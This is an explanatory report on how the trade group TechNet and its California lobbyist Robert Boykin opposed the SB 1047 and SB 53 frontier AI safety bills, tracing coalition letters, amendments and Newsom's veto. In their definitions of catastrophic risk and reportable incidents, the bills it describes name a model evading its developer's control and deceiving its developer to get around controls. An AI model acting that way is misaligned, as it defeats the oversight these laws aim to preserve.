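# Robert Boykin, TechNet and the opposition to California's frontier AI bills

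## Who Robert Boykin is and how TechNet lobbies in California

Robert Boykin is the executive director for California and the Southwest at TechNet, a US trade association that technology companies pay to represent their shared interests to lawmakers. He does this work in Sacramento, the state capital. Since 2025 he has spoken for TechNet on California's artificial intelligence bills, including Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025. A year earlier, Newsom had vetoed SB 1047, a more demanding bill. State Senator Scott Wiener, who represents San Francisco, wrote both bills. TechNet opposed both, but Boykin worked there only during the debate over SB 53.

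### The two bills and their terms

Both bills concern frontier models, the largest and most capable general-purpose AI models, such as those that run ChatGPT and Claude. Wiener distinguished them from smaller models mainly by the computing power used to train them. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), a staff analysis of the nearly final bill, the bill defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained using more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic. A foundation model has broad training data, general output and many possible uses.

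That number is the compute threshold. A chip that performs 10^15 operations a second would need about 3,200 years to reach it, and ten thousand such chips running without pause would need about four months. The threshold measures the computation used to train a model, which only indirectly indicates what the model can do, and the industry groups and the bills' supporters have argued over that difference. Each bill also had a dollar threshold. Fortune (2024) reported that SB 1047 was aimed at models that cost more than $100 million to train. The heavier duties in SB 53 apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

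SB 53 as passed defines the catastrophic risk that Wiener wanted to prevent as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. SB 1047 would have required developers to assess such risks and build in safeguards before releasing a model, while SB 53 mostly requires them to disclose what they do. Wiener called SB 53 "a transparency Bill, not a liability Bill" at a hearing in July 2025, according to the transcript *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025) in the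 database on the Legislature run by CalMatters, a California news organisation.

Preemption occurs when federal law displaces state law, or when state law displaces local law. SB 53 bars cities and counties from regulating frontier models. Congress could preempt SB 53, and in 2025 it considered and dropped a moratorium on state AI laws. Wiener complained at the July hearing that some in the industry had helped push the moratorium.

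The main dates are these:

- February 2024: Wiener introduces SB 1047, according to Lacourt (2024), in *Californian AI safety bill moving forward despite challenges*.
- 29 August 2024: the Senate gives SB 1047 its final approval.
- 29 September 2024: Newsom vetoes it and sets up a working group of experts on frontier models.
- June 2025: the working group publishes its final report. Wiener then writes several of its recommendations into SB 53, which until that point had dealt only with whistleblowers and a public computing cluster called CalCompute.
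- 16 July 2025: the Assembly's privacy committee approves SB 53 and adds third-party audits, meaning checks by an outside body on whether a developer follows its own safety rules or the law. Bloomberg Law's *California Lawmakers Beef Up AI Safety Bill Over Tech Opposition* (2025) covered the vote.
- 5 September 2025: Wiener amends the bill on the Assembly floor. The audits go.
- 11 September 2025: the privacy committee hears the bill a second time and passes it 12 to 1.
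- 13 September 2025: the Legislature passes SB 53, the Saturday vote that Gizmodo's *California Lawmakers Once Again Challenge Newsom's Tech Ties with AI Bill* describes.
- 29 September 2025: Newsom signs it, the date that the law firm O'Melveny gives in O'Melveny's *California Enacts First-of-its-Kind AI Safety Regulation* (2025).

### TechNet and its members

A group of Silicon Valley figures, including the venture capitalist John Doerr, John Chambers of Cisco and Jim Barksdale, created TechNet in 1997. According to TechNet's *Our Founders*, they wanted an organisation led by executives to deal with Washington and the state capitals on the industry's behalf. By its own count, TechNet now represents more than 100 companies. TechNet's *Our Story* puts their combined workforce at over 5 million and lists fields including cybersecurity, energy, transport and finance.

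Developers of large AI models are a minority of TechNet's members. TechNet's *Member Announcements* include OpenAI, which joined together with the data supplier Scale AI, then Anthropic, then Cohere, and later the smaller developers Liquid AI and Runway. Axios' *TechNet's new members include chips, AI companies* (2024) reported that Cohere joined on 1 October 2024, so OpenAI and Anthropic joined before that date. The announcements cover only new members, so a company that later left would still appear in them. They also include the ticket seller StubHub, the fitness app Strava and the College Board, none of which trains frontier models.

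Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, and David Zapolsky, Amazon's chief global affairs and legal officer, sit on TechNet's Executive Council. Both companies train large models. The council has ten members, according to TechNet. Mamoon Hamid, a partner at the venture capital firm Kleiner Perkins, chairs it, and Kerry McLean of the software company Intuit is vice chair. The other members include executives from Box, Etsy and Nasdaq. Linda Moore is TechNet's president and chief executive.

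TechNet lobbies in the states through what it calls its 50-state advocacy programme, which divides the country into eight regions, each with an executive director. The directors lobby legislatures and regulators, track bills and speak publicly about them, introduce member companies to policymakers, and lead a state policy committee in their region. TechNet says the whole team can also support a campaign in Congress by building coalitions and contacting elected officials locally. A state director may therefore be working on a federal campaign while fighting a state bill on the same issue.

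Boykin's region covers California, Nevada, Hawaii and Arizona, and Jose Torres is his deputy. TechNet has since added a third person in Sacramento, Robyn Hines, who came from Microsoft's state lobbying team. TechNet calls her its first California Director of Strategic Affairs.

### Boykin and his predecessor

Boykin spent more than ten years on the staff of the California State Assembly, the lower house. He started in its Sergeant-at-Arms and Special Services Department, worked as executive assistant and scheduler to Assemblymember Susan Bonilla, and became chief of staff to Assemblymember Jose Medina. His first job outside the Assembly was as government relations manager at Argo AI, a company that developed self-driving cars. He then lobbied the Legislature for the California Association of Health Plans, the trade association of the state's health insurers, before joining TechNet. None of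 these jobs was technical, and TechNet's *Robert Boykin* emphasizes his knowledge of the legislative process and his relationships with legislative staff and committee consultants, who do much of the detailed work on a bill.

Boykin started at TechNet on 17 March 2025. TechNet's announcement omits the year, but it must have been 2025 because his predecessor, Dylan Hoffman, was still testifying for TechNet on 29 August 2024, and Boykin was doing so by 16 July 2025. When Boykin was appointed, David Edmonson, who oversees TechNet's state lobbying, said his team was already tracking more than 2,600 bills from that year.

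Hoffman held the post during the fight over SB 1047 and signed for TechNet. TechNet's *Dylan Hoffman* gives him the same title that Boykin has now, with a slightly larger territory that also included New Mexico and Utah. Boykin had not yet joined TechNet, so no 2024 statement about SB 1047 should be credited to him. His testimony on SB 53 doesn't show what he thought of the earlier bill either. He did not mention SB 1047 at the July 2025 hearing, although Wiener discussed it at length and the witness just before Boykin cited Newsom's veto of it.

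### How an association works on a California bill

The work usually begins with a letter to the bill's author and the committee that will hear the bill, giving the association's position and its reasons. An association can support a bill, oppose it, or take the formal position "oppose unless amended", which means it opposes the bill as written but offers to negotiate and names the changes that would end its opposition. In September 2025, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed SB 53 outright, while TechNet, the California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber) and the Computer & Communications Industry Association opposed it unless amended.

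Committee staff read the letters and write an analysis that summarizes the bill and lists its supporters and opponents. The analysis for the July hearing on SB 53 ran to 53 pages, which Assemblymember Jacqui Irwin thought was a record. Having objections well represented in the analysis can matter more than having time to speak at the hearing. In September, Ronak Daylami, who spoke for CalChamber, kept her testimony to a few sentences because her objections were in her letter, and she thanked the staff for representing them. The listed positions can be out of date. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection warned in September that some groups might not have had time to revise theirs after the latest amendments. TechNet's position was current, since Boykin appeared in person and sided with CalChamber, which was still opposed unless the bill was amended.

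Testimony is brief. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chaired the privacy committee, had 16 bills on her agenda on 16 July 2025 and allowed each side two witnesses, with two minutes each. Daylami and Boykin were the opposition's two witnesses. Anyone else could give a name, an organisation and a position, and the lobbyist for the Computer & Communications Industry Association used this turn to endorse Daylami and Boykin's testimony. A lobbyist may do this many times in a day. CalMatters' *Tech Net*, a log of the association's appearances, lists Hoffman on eight bills on 2 July 2024.

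Much of the bargaining happens between hearings. In July, Irwin urged Wiener to spend the next two months settling his differences with the opposition, and Wiener replied that he had been "incessantly pestering" the industry for proposals. By September, committee staff listed thirteen ways in which he had narrowed the bill to meet opposition concerns. They credited the opposition in general rather than particular groups, so the list alone cannot establish what TechNet won. Amendments can also go against the lobbyists, as when a July vote added audits to the bill. The September changes were large enough that an Assembly rule sent the bill back to the committee, which gave the associations one more hearing at which to object.

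Once a bill leaves committee, an association has to reach all 80 members of the Assembly or all 40 members of the Senate. Just before the vote, it sends every member's office a floor alert, a short notice that repeats the association's position and its main reasons. If both houses pass the bill, the association's last step is to write to the governor asking for a veto.

Opponents of SB 1047 outnumbered supporters by more than three to one in a tally from a Senate analysis, Pluribus News reported, but the Senate passed the bill. Governor Newsom vetoed it a month later. Lobbying may have helped persuade him, but the sequence of events does not prove that it did, and he gave his own reasons for the veto.

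### Whose position a letter expresses

Associations often send these letters jointly, and each signs if it can accept the text as a whole. A coalition letter therefore shows that TechNet accepted the text, but not who drafted a given sentence, who insisted on it or who merely let it pass. That makes it weak evidence of what any one lobbyist thinks. A statement in one person's name is better evidence. When Newsom vetoed AB 1064, a 2025 bill on children's use of companion chatbots, TechNet issued a statement from Boykin alone. He argued that the bill would miss its own objectives and threaten students' access to useful AI tools, although he was still speaking for his employer and wrote "we" throughout.

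The July hearing on SB 53 suggests how a joint letter can hide which objections matter most to each signer. Daylami told the committee that CalChamber was "heavily concerned" about the audit requirement. Boykin spoke next and did not mention audits. He suggested that incident reporting might be better suited to national coordination, a point Daylami had not made. In a joint letter, both would have signed on to both points. At the September hearing, Boykin's only comment on the bill was that he aligned himself with CalChamber, according to the CalMatters transcript. That comment is good evidence of TechNet's position but very thin evidence of which objections mattered most to him.

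The same caution applies to the companies that fund TechNet. Anthropic had joined by October 2024, yet at that September hearing a lobbyist for Anthropic spoke in support of SB 53 a few minutes before Boykin opposed it. Other large developers stated no position that day. Diane Dixon, the committee's vice chair, asked Wiener why the big platforms were not taking a position, and he said he could not speak for them.

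## TechNet's case against SB 1047 in 2024 and the replies to it

TechNet fought SB 1047 through a coalition of business groups led by CalChamber. The coalition set out its case in a letter of 26 March 2024, six days after Wiener had amended the bill. He kept amending it until August, so several of the coalition's objections concern wording that was removed before the Legislature voted, while others still applied to the final bill.

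### What the bill required

Wiener's bill targeted much the same disasters throughout: mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure or from criminal conduct by a model acting on its own; and other threats of similar severity. The March text called a model's ability to enable these disasters a "hazardous capability". The final text called the disasters themselves "critical harms".

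The developer's duties before training changed more. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), a staff analysis of the March text, a developer first had to work out whether it could make a "positive safety determination". That meant reasonably excluding the possibility that the model had, or came close to having, a hazardous capability, with a margin for safety and for later modifications. A developer that couldn't do this had to put safeguards in place, train the model under them and then test it. The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), has no such determination and applies the safeguards to every covered developer.

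| | Text of 20 March 2024 | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | More than 10^26 operations in training, or similar expected performance | More than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million in computing costs, plus some heavily fine-tuned versions |
| Before training | Safety determination or, failing that, safeguards | Cybersecurity, shutdown capability and a written safety protocol |
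| Before release | Testing and safeguards, and no release at an unreasonable risk | Risk assessment and safeguards, and no release at an unreasonable risk |
| Audits | As appropriate | Yearly third-party audit from 2026 |
| Filings | Certification to a new Frontier Model Division, with safety determinations under penalty of perjury | Signed statement of compliance to the Attorney General |
| Maximum civil penalty | 10% of development cost excluding labour, then 30% | 10% of the cost of training compute, then 30%, and only after harm or an imminent threat |

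### The four letters

The Computer & Communications Industry Association published the March letter (CCIA 2024). Ronak Daylami of CalChamber signed it on behalf of eight organisations, and it lists Dylan Hoffman as TechNet's signatory. The Software & Information Industry Association published a second letter, dated 8 May, which lists ten organisations and again names Hoffman for TechNet (SIIA 2024). On 6 September the coalition asked Newsom to veto the bill in a letter that lists TechNet among fourteen organisations but names no individual for it (CalChamber 2024).

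It is less certain that TechNet joined the August letter, CalChamber's *Floor Alert*, which urged legislators to vote no. *Floor Alert* names only CalChamber and refers to the others as "above organizations". But TechNet was on the list of opponents in June, and most of the alert's arguments reappear in the September letter that TechNet signed.

### Size as a measure of risk

The coalition complained in March that nobody could tell which models had "similar" performance to one above the compute threshold, and that any such threshold would be obsolete within a year. It also objected to treating size as a measure of risk, because a small model can be more dangerous than a large one. It argued that the definition was both too broad and too narrow because it would impose heavy costs on responsible developers of large models but no duties on someone building a small, malicious one.

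Wiener replied that crossing the threshold was a reason to test a model and did not mean the model was dangerous. He explained in a statement printed by the Senate Judiciary Committee that average performance rises predictably with training compute, although performance on any one task is harder to predict. The largest models of the time had probably used about 10^25 operations, and testing had already found warning signs in them. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI used the bill's threshold. Wiener's reply does not deal with small models, but it is a good answer to the charge that the bill was too broad, since the developer of a large but safe model could test and release it.

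Committee staff accepted parts of the criticism. Senate staff agreed that the performance test was unclear, and the final bill omits it. In June, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) acknowledged that a 10^25 model might one day be capable of critical harm and that 10^26 models might prove harmless. The committee's amendments let a state body revise the compute threshold from 2027, but only the Legislature could lower the $100 million floor. The March performance test might have covered a cheaper model that matched an expensive one. The final bill would not have, so dropping the test strengthened the complaint that the bill was too narrow. The coalition repeated that complaint in September in nearly the same words.

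### Certifying safety before training

Developers find out what a model can do by training and testing it. The coalition wrote in March that the bill demanded a safety determination before training began, which would leave developers in "a perpetual catch-22" and stop them from training frontier models altogether. The determination also had to rule out hazardous capabilities that outside experts might bring out by fine-tuning the model (training it further on new data).

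Senate staff answered that this misread the bill. A developer had to decide whether it could make a safety determination, and the staff expected that most could not. Those developers could still train the model under safeguards and release it later unless an unreasonable risk remained. The staff were right about the text, but the coalition had a better point about the determination, which required developers to judge a model that did not yet exist.

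Wiener's next version replaced the determination with an optional "limited duty exemption". In May, the coalition called this "a distinction without a difference", because the test and the duties of a developer that could not pass it were the same. Assembly staff partly agreed. They found it confusing to ask for an assessment before a model existed, and quoted the coalition's argument to explain why. But they solved the problem by abolishing the exemption, so that every developer of a covered model would have to assess its risks.

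Wiener accepted this at the committee hearing, according to the CalMatters transcript. He also dropped the requirement that developers follow all "covered guidance", which had included industry best practices that nobody had yet specified. The coalition had attacked that requirement in both spring letters, and the final bill required developers only to consider such guidance. In August, CalChamber acknowledged that amendments had touched on the timing of training.

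The September letter still accused Wiener of demanding "unrealistic guarantees". Its signatories asked whether a developer could ever reasonably proceed with a model if it could not rule out every future misuse by a third party. Under the final text it could, because developers would have had to take only reasonable care to avoid an unreasonable risk. A court would have considered how good the developer's safety protocol was, how faithfully the developer followed it and how it compared with similar developers' protocols. Companies would still have had to guess how courts would apply that standard to a kind of disaster that had never happened.

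### Responsibility for other people's uses

The coalition argued that developers might be liable for uses of their models that they could neither foresee nor block, and that liability should rest with the user who intended harm. This matters most when a developer releases a model openly, publishing its weights (the numbers set in training) so that anyone can run or alter it. The developer cannot take the weights back. In September the coalition gave the example of a third party who fine-tunes a model on weapons data that the original developer had left out. It compared the developer to the maker of a well-built engine who is "automatically liable" when somebody else puts it in a dangerous car.

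Wiener said the liability was much narrower. He told two investment firms that the Attorney General could sue only if a developer failed to evaluate its model or reduce catastrophic risk, and a catastrophe then followed (Goldman, 2024, *California AI bill SB-1047 sparks fierce debate*). The final text was somewhat broader. A violation could bring a penalty if it caused bodily harm or property damage or posed an imminent threat to public safety, and the Attorney General could seek an injunction without showing harm.

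The engine comparison, however, leaves out the bill's limits on liability. SB 1047 held developers liable only for violations, such as failing to take reasonable care. It also excluded harms from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere, and harms from a model combined with other software if the model had not materially contributed.

Some of the best evidence for the coalition came from the Assembly committee's staff. Under the June text, the original developer remained responsible for a fine-tuned model until someone else had used 3 × 10^25 operations to tune it, nearly a third of the compute threshold. OpenAI had said that its models' behaviour begins to change after 50 to 100 training samples, which the staff estimated at about 200,000 tokens, or fragments of text. According to leaked figures, which the staff thought might be unreliable, GPT-4 was initially trained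 on 13 trillion tokens, 65 million times as many. A tiny amount of tuning could therefore alter a model while the original developer remained responsible for it, and the staff wrote that it was "not clear" the developer could guarantee its safety.

Their remedy, letting the state revise the fine-tuning threshold starting in 2027, postponed the problem. The final text also added a $10 million cost test for fine-tuning. Read literally, the text excludes cheaply tuned copies from the definition of a "covered model derivative", though this may have been a drafting error. Developers would still have had to explain how their testing dealt with later modifications.

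Wiener conceded more to the objections about shutdown and incident reports. Senate staff said the shutdown duty in the March bill covered all copies and derivatives of a model on all computers. Developers also had to report "unsafe" autonomous behaviour, a term the bill did not define. The coalition argued that nobody who published a model openly could comply, because they would have to monitor every downstream use.

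The final bill limited the shutdown duty to training and to models the developer controlled. It also excluded incidents involving derivatives outside the developer's control. The Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) described the shutdown duty as applying to models companies "directly control". The coalition acknowledged in June that amendments had taken "important steps" for the open-source community.

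Yacine Jernite, a researcher at the open-source platform Hugging Face, still had concerns. He told Goldman that he supported the aim of making developers accountable, but he thought the bill misunderstood who trains large models, since public bodies, charities and groups of researchers may do so as well as companies.

### Duties on computing clusters

The bill also required companies that rent out computers for training to collect a customer's identity, payment details and internet addresses, and to ask whether the customer planned to train a covered model. The companies had to keep records for seven years and be able to shut the work down. The coalition called this intrusive. It also pointed out that "operate" could apply to the owner of the machines, of the software that ran them or of a particular rented instance.

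Wiener called these duties "know your customer" policies and said they would help keep malicious actors and foreign adversaries from misusing AI. They applied only when a customer used enough computing power to train a covered model, and few customers rent that much. The smallest cluster within the definition could perform 10^20 operations a second, so it would take more than 11 days at full theoretical capacity to reach 10^26 operations.

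These duties changed little. The final text let operators accept a company's contact details instead of an individual's, and required them to assess whether a customer intended to "train" a covered model, not "deploy" one as in the March text. It did not define "operate". The September letter still quoted the "deploy" wording, which Wiener had already replaced.

### Penalties

The coalition objected in March to penalties of up to 10% of a model's development cost, excluding labour, for a first violation and up to 30% for each later one. It also objected to criminal liability for perjury and to court orders to delete a model. Under the March text, a developer that spent $100 million on a model, excluding labour, would face a maximum penalty of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for each later one.

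The final bill kept the percentages but applied them to the market price of the computing power used in training. For $100 million of computing power, the maximums would still have been $10 million and $30 million. A model that cost $100 million to develop, including staff, would have used less than $100 million of computing power, so the bill generally would not have covered it.

A $10 million fine is large for failing to follow a procedure, but it is only 2% of the $500 million in damage needed for a cyberattack to count as a critical harm. The final bill also reserved the penalty for violations that caused harm or an imminent threat. It dropped the perjury provision and the express power to order deletion, although a court could still grant any other relief it thought appropriate.

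The bill became harsher in one respect when Wiener's April amendments expressly authorized punitive damages. The coalition protested in May, but the final text kept the provision. The Assembly committee's staff nevertheless concluded in June that the bill's requirements were "not onerous", noting that they applied only to very expensive models and largely matched what developers already claimed to do.

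### Why the coalition still wanted a veto

By September Wiener had amended the bill to meet or narrow several of the March objections. The coalition told Newsom that the amendments had only touched "the edges" and that nobody could fine-tune a bill that was broken at its core. It objected to regulating the technology itself instead of the ways people use it. Assembly staff had described the premise behind that approach in June, when they wrote that the bill assumed advanced models were inherently risky above a certain compute threshold. Anyone who rejected that assumption would think even light duties misplaced, so clearer definitions could not settle the disagreement.

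The September letter overstated the bill in places. Its signatories complained that critical harms included automated phishing campaigns. Under the final text, a phishing campaign would count only if it led to mass casualties, at least $500 million in damage or comparably grave harm.

The coalition had a more serious argument about startups. Wiener had said that the vast majority of AI startups would have no new duties. It replied that small companies and researchers would lose access to the latest models if large developers stopped publishing them. Both could be true, since a company with no new duties can still depend on one that has them. The letter gave no evidence of how many developers would stop.

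The coalition also said the threats did not appear imminent. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited AI researchers, disagreed. Hinton called the bill "a very sensible approach", and Bengio said AI systems beyond a certain level of capability should be properly tested. Their support is evidence that leading scientists took the risks seriously, but their statements did not address the details of fine-tuning or liability. Other prominent researchers, including Andrew Ng and Fei-Fei Li, opposed the bill.

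Dan Hendrycks, whose Center for AI Safety was affiliated with one of the bill's sponsors, argued that most companies were already testing their models because of Biden's executive order. The bill would keep that requirement in law if a later president withdrew the order. Senate staff noted that seven companies, including Amazon, Google and OpenAI, had promised the White House in 2023 that they would test models before release. The coalition cited its members' support for those promises as a reason to reject the bill. Much of the dispute was therefore over whether the state should be able to enforce them.

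TechNet's members did not all agree. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called this kind of regulation premature in June, but the company later judged the bill good on balance, according to *SB 1047 was vetoed but public commentary now can assist*, a post by supporters. The coalition told Newsom it would support an executive order or a bill in 2025, perhaps based on new federal safety guidance.

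### Newsom's veto message

Newsom shared the coalition's objection to regulating models by size. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) wrote that the bill could give the public "a false sense of security" by covering only the largest and most expensive models, since smaller, specialized models might prove equally or more dangerous. He also objected that the bill applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large system, regardless of whether it was used in a high-risk setting. The coalition had similarly objected in March to regulating the technology instead of its risky applications.

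Newsom did not accept the coalition's view that the threats were too remote. He agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe, and wrote that "safety protocols must be adopted", with clear and enforceable consequences for bad actors. He wanted rules based on evidence about what AI systems could do and how they were developing. His veto message does not mention open release, liability for other people's modifications, the burden on computing clusters or the size of the penalties, although these issues took up much of the coalition's letters.

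The objection about model size does not clearly support a veto. If small models can be as dangerous as large ones, a legislature could cover more models, which would have meant more regulation than the coalition wanted. The blogger thezvi, in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, questioned how demanding the bill was, summarizing most of its duties as having, disclosing and following a safety policy. Teri Olle, whose organisation co-sponsored the bill, said in Economic Security California Action's *Veto of Popular AI Safety Legislation Ignores Overwhelming Public Support* (2024) that the veto had forfeited the country's most promising chance to put responsible guardrails on AI.

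The shared argument about size does not show that the coalition persuaded Newsom. He did not mention TechNet or the coalition in his veto message. SIIA thanked him afterwards for considering the concerns in its letter asking for a veto, but an association would probably do that even if its letter had made no difference. He had also heard from opponents outside the trade associations. CalChamber (2024) reported in August that AI researchers from seven University of California campuses, the University of Southern California and Stanford had written against the bill. Representative Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, had written letters calling for rules based on empirical data, according to the House Science Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto* (2024). Newsom's demand for empirical evidence is at least as close to her argument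 as to TechNet's.

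## TechNet's position on SB 53 in 2025 and how the bill was narrowed

The expert working group that Newsom set up when he vetoed SB 1047 shaped SB 53. The group's leaders were Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, who had opposed the earlier bill; Jennifer Tour Chayes, a dean at the University of California, Berkeley; and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. They published their final report on 17 June 2025 without endorsing any bill. Wiener's office then changed SB 53 to "more closely align" with the report, according to Tech Policy Press' *California Signed a Landmark AI Safety Law. What to Know About SB53*. TechNet and its allies cited the same report in arguing against him.

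### The working group's report

The group summed up its approach as "trust but verify". Developers know more than anyone else about their own models, so the group wanted them to disclose the risks they found and what they did about them. It gave the example of tobacco companies, which had concealed what they knew about lung cancer. It also called third-party risk assessment "essential", because it thought developers alone could not fully understand a technology this new.

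The group also favoured a system for reporting serious incidents that would be mandatory for developers and voluntary for users. On whistleblowers, it noted that a company can take an obvious risk and violate its own safety policy without breaking any law. Many existing protections cover only reports of illegal conduct.

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the staff analysis for the July hearing, notes that some of the group's evidence came from the developers. Google had written that revisions of its Gemini 2.5 Pro model might be able to significantly help with major cyberattacks within months. OpenAI had written in April 2025 that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. Both companies published these warnings voluntarily.

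### What the law requires

The law places its heaviest duties on large frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Each must publish a "frontier AI framework" that explains how the developer decides whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, what it does about that risk, how it protects unreleased model weights and how it uses outside evaluators. The law sets no safety standard, but a developer must follow the framework it publishes. It must also review the framework every year, and publish and justify any material change within 30 days.

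Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model or a substantially modified one. A smaller company's report needs little more than the release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic risk assessments and say how much outside evaluators were involved. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from models it uses internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses.

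All frontier developers must report a critical safety incident to the same office within 15 days. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Four kinds of event count:

- someone steals, alters or gains unauthorized access to model weights, and death or injury results;
- a catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm;
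- a developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

Employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of such incidents may report a specific and substantial danger, or a violation of the law, without retaliation. Large developers must also give them an anonymous way to report internally. The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer.

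Few companies are large enough to have all these duties. San Francisco Public Press counted five in the Bay Area: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI.

### What TechNet and its allies asked for

TechNet set out its position on SB 53 in two joint letters, both opposing the bill unless it was amended. A coalition led by CalChamber wrote the first, dated 12 July 2025, in response to the 8 July version of the bill. TechNet, CalChamber and the Computer & Communications Industry Association wrote the second after Wiener's amendments of 5 September. Boykin has no known written statement on SB 53 and spoke only briefly at the hearings, so the letters are the fullest account of TechNet's position.

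The main requests from July, and the text two months later, were these:

| Request in the July letter | Text of 5 September |
|---|---|
| Base coverage on a model's risk, not the developer's size | Compute threshold remains, and the revenue threshold is higher |
| Don't let the Attorney General decide alone who is covered | The Department of Technology advises and the Legislature decides |
| Merge overlapping definitions of risk | "Dangerous capability" becomes part of "catastrophic risk" |
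| Exclude publicly available information and immaterial contributions to harm | Both excluded |
| Exclude blackmail, theft by deception and cyber threats | Extortion, theft and cyberattacks still count if a model acts without meaningful human oversight |
| Require less detail in safety documents | Developers describe their approach instead of giving "specific detail" |
| Accept existing model cards in place of a new report | The report remains, but a model card can contain it |
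| Penalize only intentional or reckless false statements | Exemption for reasonable statements made in good faith |
| Allow flexibility on the 15-day incident deadline | The deadline remains, but developers can amend a report later |
| Separate the duties of original and downstream developers | No express rule |
| Give companies 60 days to correct a violation | No correction period |

The coalition's argument about size was stronger than in 2024. It cited DeepSeek, a Chinese company, as a small developer with an influential and potentially risky model. The working group had used the same example and called developer-based thresholds "generally undesirable". The coalition also quoted the group's view that a compute threshold works best as an initial filter, if legislators use one at all. The coalition left out the next sentence, in which the group wrote that training compute might still be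 the most attractive cost-based measure.

In September the coalition told Wiener that the bill applied to a model above the compute threshold only if its developer had at least $500 million in revenue. That was wrong, because smaller frontier developers still had to publish basic reports, disclose incidents and follow the whistleblower rules. They were exempt from the framework and the risk summaries, so the objection was fair for those duties. A model below the compute threshold was not covered at all, however dangerous it was. But the coalition did not offer a test of dangerousness that the state could apply immediately, though in July it had suggested that the bill might allow for future national or international benchmarks.

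The coalition compared publishing detailed cybersecurity practices to a bank putting the location of its cameras online. Wiener's September text reduced this problem by requiring less detail and making the summaries on internal use confidential. The coalition then objected that the state might not keep the summaries safe and that reporting every three months was unnecessary. It did not mention that a developer could propose another schedule. It cited the working group's advice to be careful with "specific details about concrete vulnerabilities". That advice fits the July text better than confidential summaries, although a state office holding such summaries from every large developer would be an attractive target for hackers.

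The coalition also argued that California's whistleblower laws already covered AI workers, and it preferred those laws because they depend on whether someone broke the law. The working group had identified that requirement as the gap in existing protections. The coalition's argument about uncertainty was stronger, because researchers may disagree in good faith about whether an experiment poses a "specific and substantial danger", and a company cannot know in advance which view a court will take.

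### What changed between July and September

The coalition wrote its first letter four days before the privacy committee strengthened the bill, so a comparison needs three versions.

| | 8 July | After the July committee vote | 5 September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third-party audits | None | Yearly from 2030 | None |
| Revenue threshold | None | $100 million | $500 million for the heavier duties |
| Maximum penalty | Left blank | $10 million, for repeated knowing violations that create a grave risk | $1 million |
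| Casualties in a catastrophe | More than 100 | More than 50 | More than 50 |
| Contractors as whistleblowers | Protected | Protected | Not protected |
| Risk assessments of internal use | Published | Published | Confidential summaries to the state |
| Theft of model weights | Always reportable | Always reportable | Reportable if death or injury results |

Of the changes in the table, only the one to the casualty threshold made the bill stricter and lasted. It was already in the committee's July amendments, although San Francisco Public Press dated it to 5 September. Bauer-Kahan, the committee's chair, had told Wiener at a hearing that a hundred deaths "seems like a lot".

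The audits were probably cut from the bill before 5 September. The Assembly Appropriations Committee, which considers what bills cost the state, approved SB 53 with amendments on 29 August by 11 votes to 1, and the new text appeared on 2 September, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). The California Legislature's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), a staff analysis of that text, gives the $500 million threshold and repeats the list of July additions without the audits. Some of the analysis's wording is left over from July, so the omission is good evidence but not proof. The committee decides privately which bills on its "suspense file" will go forward, so it is hard to find out who asked for a change at that stage.

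The September version of SB 53 cut the maximum penalty by 90% for the worst repeat offenders but raised it a hundredfold for minor paperwork errors. The July version had three tiers of penalties. A developer that unknowingly published a document late, without endangering anyone, faced at most $10,000 and had 30 days to correct a first violation. The September version replaced the tiers with a single limit of $1 million and required courts to consider severity. A court would be unlikely to impose anything near $1 million for a late document, but the coalition reasonably complained that the bill now allowed it.

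### How much of this was TechNet's doing

Erik Mebust, Wiener's communications director, told San Francisco Public Press that Wiener had held discussions with TechNet and that Anthropic had given technical assistance. He said the changes to the bill came out of discussions with the governor's office, technology companies, advocacy groups, safety experts and academics. When the newspaper asked who had made particular edits, Wiener's staff said they were unable to answer.

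The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's September analysis, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), attributes the narrowing to opposition concerns, but not all of the changes it lists addressed concerns in the joint letters. One of them, the higher revenue threshold, went against the coalition's main argument, and the coalition complained about it.

The change that best matches the coalition's objections is the one to the Attorney General's power to redefine who was covered. The coalition had objected to that power at length in July, and Wiener gave the final decision to the Legislature. The merged definitions also match the coalition's objections, although the Chamber of Progress, a separate industry group, had called the definition of catastrophic risk vague too. The exclusions for public information and immaterial contributions are weaker evidence of the coalition's influence, because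 Wiener had put similar ones in the final text of SB 1047 and could have taken them from there.

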